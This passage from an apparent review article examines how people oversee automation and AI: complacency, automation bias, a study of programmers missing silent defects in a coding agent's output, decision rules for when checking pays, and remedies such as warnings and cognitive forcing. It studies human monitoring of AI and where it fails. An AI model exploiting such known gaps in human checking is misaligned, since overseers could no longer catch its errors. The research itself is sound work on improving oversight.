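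The share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis also varied widely between experiments, from 74% in the one with missed alarms to 12.5% among the 88. This is partly because half of the 88 had already seen a wrong diagnosis that day, but even among the other half the share was only about 20%. The 88 had also passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid. Knowing the system better may have helped them recognise contradictions, although none of the experiments tested this.

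### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

Unlike the students in Berlin, who knew exactly which readings would prove a diagnosis wrong, people who supervise AI systems often have to work out for themselves what would prove the AI wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who each completed six short Python programming tasks. An AI agent wrote the code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

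Before handing in a task, participants had to run automatic checks and pass them. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In another two, the code had an obvious defect that made the checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

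In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced what happened in the 71 silent-defect cases that had a usable result.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that failed just before it |
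|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant checks beyond the compulsory test | 65 | 6 |
| A check concerns a relevant requirement | 40 | 23 |
| A check produces evidence that reveals the defect | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognises the defect | 30 | 5 |
| The participant corrects it | 26 | 4 |

Participants corrected two more defects in another way, at least one of them by reading the code without running a relevant test. In total, they corrected 28 of 71 defects, a miss rate of 61%.

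Hardly anyone relied on the compulsory test alone. Interventions were lost most often because participants ran checks that could not have found the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. They may have felt careful, but they hadn't asked what in particular could be wrong. One participant who did ask noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, then tested this and found that the code failed.

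The counts also show how much improving each step could help. If every participant who had the evidence on the screen had recognised the defect, and had corrected it as often as those who did recognise it, the number of corrected defects would have risen from 28 to about 32. If every participant had made a relevant check and then done as well as those who did, the number would have risen to about 46. The second estimate is probably too high, since people who don't think of a relevant check may also be worse at interpreting one.

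Failures came later in the life-support simulation than among the programmers. Of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiments, 13 had not opened all the evidence. Of the programmers' 43 misses, 34 occurred before the participant had any evidence that could reveal the defect. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the students had learned what to look for. Such training is possible for a system with nine known faults, but a coding agent can make mistakes that nobody has listed.

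#### How far the programming results extend

The boundaries between the middle stages are approximate because they depend on judgement. One researcher classified the participants' messages and tests, and a second, who classified about a quarter of them, agreed 75% of the time. This uncertainty does not affect the number of corrected defects.

The 61% miss rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the ignored refunds in nine of 12 cases. In another task, the agent merged two bookings when one ended exactly as the other began, and only one of 12 participants caught the error. Results also varied with programming skill, with beginners correcting 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some beginners may have been unable to find the defect at all, and a strict definition would not count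 those cases as missed interventions.

The experiment shows where the checking failed, but not that working with an agent caused the misses, since no group wrote its own code or reviewed the same code presented as a colleague's.

#### Confidence and time

Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements on a five-point scale. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected the defect, so it gave almost no indication of which code was wrong. It also barely changed after they saw the results of their first three tasks.

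Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But because people used the scale differently, a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably differ between tasks where participants caught a defect and tasks where they missed one.

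Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis also spent longer reading. But making people spend more time wouldn't necessarily help. Part of the difference must be a result of catching the defect, since it then has to be corrected and the correction tested.

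Participants corrected 51% of the silent defects in the second set of three tasks, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the compulsory test, since more than nine in ten had done so from the start. The clearest change was in recognising defects. When participants had evidence that revealed a defect, they failed to recognise it in four of 15 cases in the first set and one of 20 in the second. Practice and seeing the first results may both have helped. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly from then on.

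#### After a visible failure

Overall, an obvious failure by the agent did not make people more careful on the next task, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

However, the timing seemed to matter. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants corrected it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they corrected it in one of 11. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggested that a failure restores scrutiny only briefly.

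But the 11 cases came from only six people. If the effect had worn off, participants should have gone back to catching about 39% of the defects, but they caught only 9%. A correct result straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but with so few people, it is easier to believe that this group was unusual. Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the finding suggestive.

It also conflicts with the second life-support experiment, in which one wrong diagnosis at the start kept students checking more thoroughly for two hours. The kind of failure may explain the difference. The students first met the same kind of failure they would face later. The programmers met a defect that the automatic checks caught, which shows that the agent makes mistakes but also suggests that the checks will find them. If people learn only about the kind of failure they have met, as Bahner and colleagues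 found, seeing the checks catch one defect does little to prepare programmers for a defect that the checks miss.

### The integrated model and learned carelessness

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also sets out a model of how attention to the automation rises and falls. How closely a person checks the automation depends on the automation itself (for example, its reliability), the situation (for example, the number of other tasks) and the person. When attention falls, people may leave evidence unopened, or open it without taking it in. This can result in an omission or commission error, but only if the automation is wrong at that moment.

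The model also has two feedback loops, which describe how attention changes with experience. In the positive loop, correct advice increases trust, and people who trust the automation check it less. Because the automation is usually right, checking less saves effort and does no visible harm, so they check even less. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", an idea that Lüdtke and Möbus applied to operators in 2005. In the negative loop, a failure reduces trust and people check more.

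Operators might become careless because automation is usually right. If it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, for example, an operator who stops checking will have, on average, 999 reassuring experiences for each bad one.

The experiment with 88 students tested both loops. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some then saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20. The figures for trust and checking come from the students who saw 20.

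| Proposed link | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct advice increases trust | Supported. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had met no failure. |
| Correct advice reduces checking | Not supported. Students who had met no failure opened about 92% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline. |
| More correct advice leads to more errors | Not supported. Without an earlier failure, 6 of 22 students erred after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. |
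| A failure reduces trust | Supported. Trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. |
| A failure increases checking | Supported. Students who had met one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings. |
| A failure reduces later errors | Supported. Of the students who had met one, 2 of 44 erred, compared with 9 of 44 of the others. |

So the experiment supports the negative loop much better than the positive one. Even for the negative loop, it is doubtful that trust links failure to checking. After an early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed high the whole time. If trust had controlled how much students checked, they should have checked less as it returned. Perhaps the failure led students to form a checking habit that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid.

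Two hours may also be too short for carelessness to develop, since operators work with the same automation for months or years. The students had just learned how to check, knew that researchers were recording them, and expected the session to go on. The decline that Molloy and Parasuraman found within half an hour is consistent with learned carelessness, but people doing three tasks at once may instead have been getting tired.

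A failure can make people more careful only if they find out about it. This limits the negative loop in practice, but these experiments don't show how much. Nobody told the doctors in the heart-sound experiment which recommendations were wrong, and their trust in the AI fell only slightly. A programmer who hands in code with a silent defect, confident that it meets every requirement, has no reason to count it as a failure until somebody discovers the defect. Until then, the task in which they failed to intervene reassures them about the agent.

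## Whether infrequent checking is a fault or a rational choice

An operator whose decision aid has been right 999 times has some reason to check it less. The psychologist Neville Moray doubted that shifting attention away from steady automation is a mistake, and he developed this point with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003. Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent merely for missing a failure. Aerossurance quotes them as saying that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

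### The argument for checking less

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can attend to only a few things at once, so a look at one instrument is a look taken away from another.
2. Operators should therefore divide their looks according to how likely each part of the system is to fail and how much a failure would cost.
3. Reliable automation rarely fails, so it deserves few looks.
4. An operator who looks rarely will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if he has divided his attention perfectly.
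5. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the operator was complacent.

To prove complacency, a researcher has to record how often an operator looked and compare that with how often the operator should have looked. Moray called operators complacent if they looked too seldom, sceptical if they looked too often, and "eutactic" if they looked about as often as they should.

It is hard to work out how often someone should look. Moray and Inagaki used the sampling theorem from communication engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles per second, samples taken 2*W* times per second are enough to reconstruct it. If a needle's fastest movement is one cycle every ten seconds (*W* = 0.1), someone needs to look at it every five seconds. In the 1960s, John Senders had people watch several moving needles. They looked more often at the faster ones, but a little too often at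 the slow ones and not often enough at the fast ones.

The theorem also implies that a few needles can take up most of an operator's time. Three needles with *W* at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 need 1.6 looks per second in total. If each look takes half a second, they occupy 80% of the operator's time.

The theorem is hard to apply to anything more complicated than gauge needles. A valve that jams produces an abrupt change, which has no upper frequency limit, so the theorem gives no adequate rate of checking. It also doesn't account for consequences, so under it a reactor gauge and a cabin thermometer would be checked equally often if their readings changed at the same speed. Experienced operators can often predict one reading from another, so they need to look less often. A computer's diagnosis has no frequency at all, because it is not a fluctuating signal.

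### A rule for when to check

For a decision aid, a simple rule from decision theory is more useful. Checking an output pays when

chance of failure × loss from a failure × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

with the loss and the cost in the same units, such as money or minutes of work. Suppose that an aid fails once in 1,000 outputs, and that a check costs 1 and catches 80% of failures. The table gives the expected total cost over 1,000 outputs.

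| Loss from a failure | Operator never checks | Operator checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

If the loss is 500, a check saves 0.4 on average and costs 1, so it is not worth making. If the loss is 5,000, the check saves 4 on average and is well worth making. Checking breaks even at a loss of 1,250.

Below the break-even point, an operator who follows the rule never checks, so he misses every failure that only a check would reveal. These still count as missed interventions, so his miss rate is 100%. Above that point, the same operator with the same aid would have a miss rate of 20%. A miss rate is therefore weak evidence of an operator's diligence unless one also knows the stakes.

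The rule also implies that making an aid more reliable may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose the loss is 5,000 and the aid improves from one failure in 1,000 outputs to one in 5,000. Before the improvement, the operator checks everything and misses 200 of the 1,000 failures in a million outputs. Afterwards a check saves only 0.8, which is less than it costs, so he stops checking and misses all 200 failures that remain. The improvement still halves the total cost, because nobody has to make a million checks.

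The rule can be adapted to gauges too. Suppose a failure stays correctable for 10 minutes. An operator who looks every 10 minutes gets one chance to catch each failure. Looking every 20 minutes takes half the effort but gives a chance to catch only half the failures. Because effort and benefit fall in proportion, if looking every 20 minutes is worth the effort, looking every 10 is too. In this simple model, the ideal operator looks every 10 minutes or never. Intermediate rates make sense when some failures allow more time than others, or when the operator is unsure how often the system fails.

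### What the operator would have to know

Operators are usually unsure of the risk of a failure. In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, the consultant Gemma Innes-Jones describes them as weighing the perceived benefit of monitoring less against the perceived risk of a failure. She adds that experience may lower the perceived risk, whether or not the real risk has changed.

Experience is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems. If an operator has checked *n* outputs and found no errors, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At a loss of 5,000, checking is no longer worthwhile when the aid fails less than once in 4,000 outputs. To be confident of that from experience alone, the operator would have to check about 12,000 outputs without finding an error. Outputs accepted unchecked don't count unless their errors would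 have become known some other way.

Aerossurance describes a case in which people relied on far less evidence. Near Doncaster in May 2015, a team of railway workers walked back from a job along a line where trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and they had a near miss. No automation was involved, but an operator who trusts an aid because it worked well for one morning is reasoning in the same way.

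An operator can reduce this uncertainty by checking a few outputs even when the rule doesn't justify checking them all. At a loss of 500, checking one output in 20 costs 0.05 per output and saves 0.02, a net cost of 0.03. If the aid then deteriorated to one failure in 100, the operator would find an error after about 2,500 outputs on average. Each check would now save 4, so he should start checking every output. An operator who never checked might not notice the change until the losses became obvious. Moray's argument therefore justifies infrequent checking much better than it justifies never checking.

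### Measuring people against required checking

Moray's objection applies to the 1993 monitoring experiment because the researchers counted missed failures, not how often people checked the gauges. But his argument hardly excuses the people whose checking routine led them to miss nearly half of all malfunctions, unless they thought the gauges didn't matter.

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tried to meet the objection by listing the necessary readings in the simulated life-support task. They called the list a normative model, Moray's term for a standard of correct sampling. Bahner and colleagues treated opening every reading on the list as the absence of complacency, and found that students opened only 60% of them on average.

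The list sets out what a complete check consists of, but it leaves out how often the aid fails, how much is lost when a failure is missed, and how much effort checking takes, so it can't be used to judge whether a complete check was worth making. By this standard, an aid that fails every other time would need the same amount of checking as one that fails once in a million.

A rough calculation for the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that checking a diagnosis may not have saved students time. A student who had seen 18 correct diagnoses in a row might reasonably put the chance that the next was wrong at one in 20. A wrong repair order wasted the 60 seconds that a repair took, and a new diagnosis might take another 40. Even a perfect check would then save only five seconds on average, and opening and reading two to four displays probably took longer. The students received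 €70 for completing the study, so a wrong repair did not cost them money. Concern for the imaginary crew's oxygen could make checking worthwhile, but the researchers had put no value on the oxygen.

The students did have an explicit warning to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Such an instruction can give people a good reason to check even when they estimate that checking isn't worthwhile, because whoever wrote it may know more about the failure rate and the losses. For example, an airline has statistics on false engine warnings that no single pilot could collect. But an instruction can also be poorly reasoned. If a supervisor tells an operator to check everything without leaving time to do so, an incomplete check is disobedience but doesn't show that the operator divided his attention badly.

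The students' departures from the instruction partly fit the rational account. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required two, and 93.1% when it required three or four. For the hardest diagnoses, they completed 91.1% of the steps. So they checked less when checking took more work, although the differences are small and most students largely followed the instruction. Manzey and colleagues call one change "optimization", the gradual neglect of readings that were useful but not essential.

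The rational account is much worse at explaining the 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They made the effort to check and gained nothing from it. If they were clicking only to satisfy the researchers, who they knew were recording them, then the clicks made sense but were not really checks. Anyone who counted how often they looked, as Moray proposed, would have found no fault with them.

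### Judging a choice by its result

Researchers can make the same mistake with people who do check and then defer to the automation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, accept much of the argument that relying on automation can be rational. They do not count it as bias when an operator ignores contrary evidence that poor design or a heavy workload made impractical to consult. They also think deferring can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot verify in a reasonable time.

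But Jovchevski and colleagues diagnose excessive trust partly from whether decisions turned out to be right. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with an AI's help, the pathologists replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues class the 38 as automation bias.

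The pathologists deferred in all 67 cases, and nothing in these totals indicates that they could have told in advance the 38 cases where deferring did harm from the 29 where it helped. The totals are therefore no evidence that deferring was a worse choice in the 38 cases than in the 29. They are only weak evidence that deferring was a bad policy, because if it were as likely to help as to harm, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The size of the errors also matters, since a policy that causes many small errors may still be good if it prevents a few large ones.

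### Who bears the loss and who pays for the check

Jovchevski and colleagues are more persuasive about work in which a mistake harms someone else. They consider it negligent to accept an output without looking at accessible evidence when lives are at stake, because the operator exposes other people to a risk he could have avoided. The checking rule accounts for this only if it specifies whose losses count.

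Suppose that in the earlier example with a loss of 5,000, the loss falls on a patient. Each check takes the doctor time worth 1, and she expects to lose 200 through complaints and embarrassment if she misses an error. A check saves her 0.001 × 200 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she does better not to check. But it saves the doctor and patient together 4, so her choice is wrong even though it is rational in the narrow sense. Checking would be in her own interest only if she bore at least a quarter of the loss.

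The mismatch can also lead an employer to demand too much checking. An employer who bears the losses but doesn't pay for the operator's time, for instance because the operator must meet the same quota anyway, will want every output checked even at a loss of 500, where checking wastes effort. Operators who ignore that instruction may be making better use of their time, but if a failure gets through, the employer can cite the instruction against them.

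Sometimes it is in a professional's interest to follow the system whatever a check would reveal. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable. These respondents preferred to use the tools anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. In American medicine, a system called NarxCare scores patients' risk from drugs such as opioids. Doctors who want to prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and in extreme cases risk losing their licence.

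Jovchevski and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because the professionals may not trust the system at all. Under the rule, the penalty lowers the chance that a check catches anything, because a doctor who is afraid to override the system gains nothing by finding that it is wrong. Training her to check more carefully would not help, so her employer would have to make it safer to disagree with the system.

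### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Moray wanted researchers to prove complacency before alleging it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that the concept was worth proving. They used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that it merely replaces one label with another, that no observation could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

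The charges are fair when an investigator infers complacency from the accident itself. He then explains the missed failure by the crew's complacency, but his only evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the failure. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Track work has little to do with supervising automation, and a term that fits three-quarters of the cases does little to distinguish one accident from another.

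Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied to this paper and to an earlier one by Dekker and Woods. They defended the three concepts in their title, including situation awareness, which means a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, distinguish them from performance, and make claims about them that evidence could disprove. The exchange was bad-tempered, and they complained that their critics had caricatured their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra".

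Complacency is not one of the three, and the defence covers it only if researchers measure checking separately from the misses that complacency is supposed to explain. The Berlin group did this, and one of their predictions failed because correct advice did not lead students to open fewer of the necessary readings. So claims about complacency can be shown to be false when researchers define it by what people check.

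In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, De Winter (2014) proposed a way to settle the dispute. He suggested that concepts such as workload are mainly operational, meaning that the measuring procedure, such as the NASA-TLX questionnaire, defines them rather than detecting a hidden state. On that view, complacency in the Berlin experiments is the proportion of necessary readings that a student left unopened.

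This removes the argument about whether complacency exists, but it also means that complacency cannot explain why the student left readings unopened. An investigator who writes that an operator opened 60% of the readings still has to find out which ones the operator skipped, how long they would have taken and what else he had to do at the time. Dekker and Hollnagel had similarly urged researchers to study the characteristics of people's performance instead of inferring their states of mind.

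## What makes people intervene more often, and at what cost

Researchers have tried to get operators to check automation more by holding them accountable, giving them a partner, warning them about the automation, explaining its output and making them reach their own judgement first. Many of these experiments measured only how often people failed to correct wrong output. An employer choosing a remedy also needs to know how people treat correct output, since people who become more suspicious of automation may override it more often when it is right.

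### When fewer misses mean more mistakes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong in ways the operator could correct. The operator misses 40% of the needed interventions. He also overrides 2% of the 900 correct decisions, replacing each with a wrong one. A new procedure halves his miss rate, but he now overrides 5% of the correct decisions.

| | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
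| Missed interventions | 40 | 20 |
| Needless interventions | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 58 | 65 |

The operator catches 20 more errors but introduces 27 new ones, so the operator and the automation together make seven more errors than before. Recorded interventions rise from 78 to 125, which a manager could easily mistake for better supervision.

More generally, a remedy does more good than harm when, for the average decision,

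error rate × fall in miss rate × cost of a miss > (1 − error rate) × rise in needless rate × cost of a needless intervention + cost of extra checking

where the error rate is the share of decisions that the automation gets wrong and the operator could correct, and the needless rate is the share of correct decisions that the operator overrides. In the example, if checking costs nothing, the new procedure is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1.35 times as bad as a needless intervention. Cancer screening would easily pass that test. But checking does cost something. Two extra minutes per decision come to 33 hours of work over 1,000 decisions.

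The balance also depends on how good the automation is. If it made 10 correctable errors instead of 100 in 1,000 decisions, the same change in the operator's behaviour would prevent two misses and cause about 30 needless interventions. A procedure that works well with poor automation can therefore do harm once the automation improves.

Not every remedy involves this trade-off. Signal detection theory distinguishes how much evidence people require before they override from how well they can tell wrong output from right. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious lowers the amount of evidence they require, so they miss fewer errors but intervene needlessly more often. A remedy that helps them tell wrong output from right can reduce both misses and needless interventions.

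In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore define their most demanding standard of oversight as correcting wrong output and trusting correct output, ideally so that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose a less demanding standard, that people should do no worse with the AI than without it.

### Making people answer for the result

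If people leave part of the monitoring to a computer as they might to a teammate, making them personally accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with 181 students on simulated flights. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects of the work did not reduce these errors, possibly because students who expect questions about one part of the job have a reason to neglect the rest.

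Accountability did not help professionals in the same way. In their 1998 simulation, Mosier and colleagues held some of the airline pilots accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and their own lives are at stake, so an experimenter's demand may have added little.

When the researchers reexamined the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This finding is weaker than the students' result because the researchers didn't assign the pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so making others feel accountable might have no effect.

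Accountability can also discourage intervention. The American doctors who risk sanctions for prescribing outside a system's recommendations are accountable for overriding it but not for following it. An employer who asks operators to justify every override but never an acceptance should expect fewer interventions, both needed and unneeded.

### A partner, a briefing or a reminder

Skitka tested three other remedies at once in her experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews were pairs and half were students flying alone. Some students were told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, some that they must, and the rest that they must and why, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

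Having a partner made no significant difference. If two people had watched independently, and each had missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. But the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work, so adding a second person also added a second competing task, as it often does in a real cockpit.

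The reminder to verify made no difference either. It appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt.

The briefing did reduce one kind of error.

| Instructions to students | Average commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check, with a briefing on the typical errors | 2.59 |

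The difference between the top and bottom rows is fairly clear. But judging by the spread of the scores, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the bottom two rows about one time in seven, so an explanation may be no better than a firm order.

Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors, although the briefing told students to keep monitoring when the aid was silent. When the aid is silent, students get no instruction that might remind them of the briefing. Students in Berlin who experienced missed alarms in training did watch more closely between alarms, so experiencing the problem may help even though having it described does not.

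The published comparison covers only the events where the aid failed. A student who ignored all of the aid's announcements would have made no commission errors, so the lower figure could reflect better checking or just more suspicion of the aid.

Mosier's group reported in 2001 that they found no benefit from briefings or prompts in a companion simulation with 48 professional pilots. As Skitka points out, all the pilots flew in pairs, so the simulation can't show whether they would have done worse alone.

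### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a warning does not seem to have led to needless interventions, though it plausibly could have. In the experiment, 175 university students were asked to diagnose a fictional disease from 60 pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if cells of one colour outnumbered those of the other. An AI's recommendation appeared above each picture. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

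Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The table compares the groups' errors on the samples that the AI got wrong with their errors on the mirror-image samples (60% dark cells), which were about as hard to judge but came with correct recommendations.

| | "20% are wrong" | "80% are correct" | No figure |
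|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Errors on similar samples when it was right | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Errors over all 60 samples | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The warning more than halved the miss rate and had little or no effect on how people treated correct recommendations, so their results improved overall. It is less certain that the wording matters, because the two statements give the same information and the seven-point difference between those groups could easily be due to chance.

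The warning apparently did not work by correcting people's beliefs about the AI. At the end, the group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet this group followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Perhaps the warning led people to look at the cells before the label, which would help whatever they thought the error rate was.

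A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked about as well. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not. The benefit seemed to last after the researchers switched the AI off, when people who had read the warning misclassified about 14% of these samples, compared with about 28% for those who had not. The third experiment added a group that never had an AI, and this group did better on such samples than people who had the AI and a warning.

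These are good results for a one-sentence warning that takes almost no effort to add. But the contrary evidence was right below the recommendation, people had no other task, and the experiment took only about 15 minutes. A warning can remind people to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to check. The medical students in the prescribing experiment also knew that alerts were sometimes wrong, and they still made many errors when they had to look up the evidence.

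### Showing when to doubt the aid

A general warning applies equally to every output. An operator with limited time would benefit more from knowing which outputs to doubt.

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using an aid for detecting ice on aircraft, similar to the one in Sarter's earlier study. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current diagnosis. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

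An aid that marks the outputs it is uncertain about can make checking much more efficient. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 80 of the wrong ones. An operator who checks only those 200 does a fifth of the work of checking everything and could catch four-fifths of the errors. The remaining 800 outputs contain 20 errors, or one in 40. Whether to check those as well depends on how much harm a missed error would do, as it does for any other output.

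The display can help only if the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If it marked 200 outputs at random, they would contain about 20 of the 100 errors, and an operator who trusted the marks would let the other 80 through. Confidence displays are also unlikely to help with errors of omission, because an alarm that has not detected a fault produces no diagnosis for the display to rate. Designers would instead have to show how well the sensors were working.

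### Explaining the output

Explanations of why an AI reached its answer have had disappointing results, even though they should help people spot bad reasoning. According to Vicente and Matute, some studies found that explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises a series of five studies with 731 people. The results suggest that explanations reduce overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the problem oneself. For example, checking whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall is quicker than finding a way through.

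An explanation of a medical image rarely makes checking that easy. In the study of arm and hand X-rays, a radiographer who looked at the area highlighted by the heat map still had to decide whether the bone was broken, which was the original task. Under the checking rule, an explanation is useful if it reduces the effort of checking. If it only makes the answer more convincing, checking takes as much effort as before, and the operator may think a failure is less likely.

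### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think for themselves instead of giving them more to read. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported the best-known positive result. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

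The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. People had to give an answer before they saw the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. In two comparison conditions, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. One of these also showed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. Other participants had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom worked under two conditions.

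Forcing reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions, from 64% to 48%. The next table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. The published averages cover all questions and the questions the AI got wrong. The figures for the questions it got right are calculated from those averages.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
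| AI shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| AI with forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by using it. But it seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. The five-point figure is an estimate from rounded averages, but the researchers also found no significant improvement across all questions.

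Forcing would still be worthwhile in a job where following wrong advice does more damage than rejecting correct advice. When choosing ingredients, people would have done best by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

Neither the kind of forcing nor the note about confidence made a significant difference. People found the systems with forcing more complex, and they caught the AI's errors best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If an employer lets staff choose their own settings, staff may therefore switch the forcing off.

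Buçinca and colleagues also suspected that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy demanding thought (those with a high "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the others. The share that named the right ingredient to remove rose by 21 points in this group and 17 among the others, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between the two groups is weak.

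#### Why the same remedy failed with heart sounds

In the 2026 heart-sound experiment, committing to a diagnosis first did not protect doctors against a deteriorating AI. The two tasks differ in what people could learn by comparing their answer with the AI's. Someone who had noticed rice on the plate could see that the AI's list left it out, and so knew that the AI was wrong and why. A doctor who thought she had heard a murmur and then read "normal" learned only that the AI disagreed. The AI's advertised accuracy also gave her a good reason to doubt what she had heard.

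If this is the explanation, forcing should also fail when people predict something they cannot yet observe. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants that fits this prediction. Three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. Assessors cannot yet see whether a patient will become violent, so committing to a judgment early gives them an opinion but no proof. Forcing had particularly little effect on participants with a low need for cognition.

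Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The AI in the meal task was equally unreliable throughout instead of deteriorating, and the meal experiment pooled three kinds of forcing, while the doctors tried only one. An experiment that varied only how visible the AI's errors were would show which difference matters. Until then, the positive result from the meal task gives little reason to expect forcing to help much in diagnosis.

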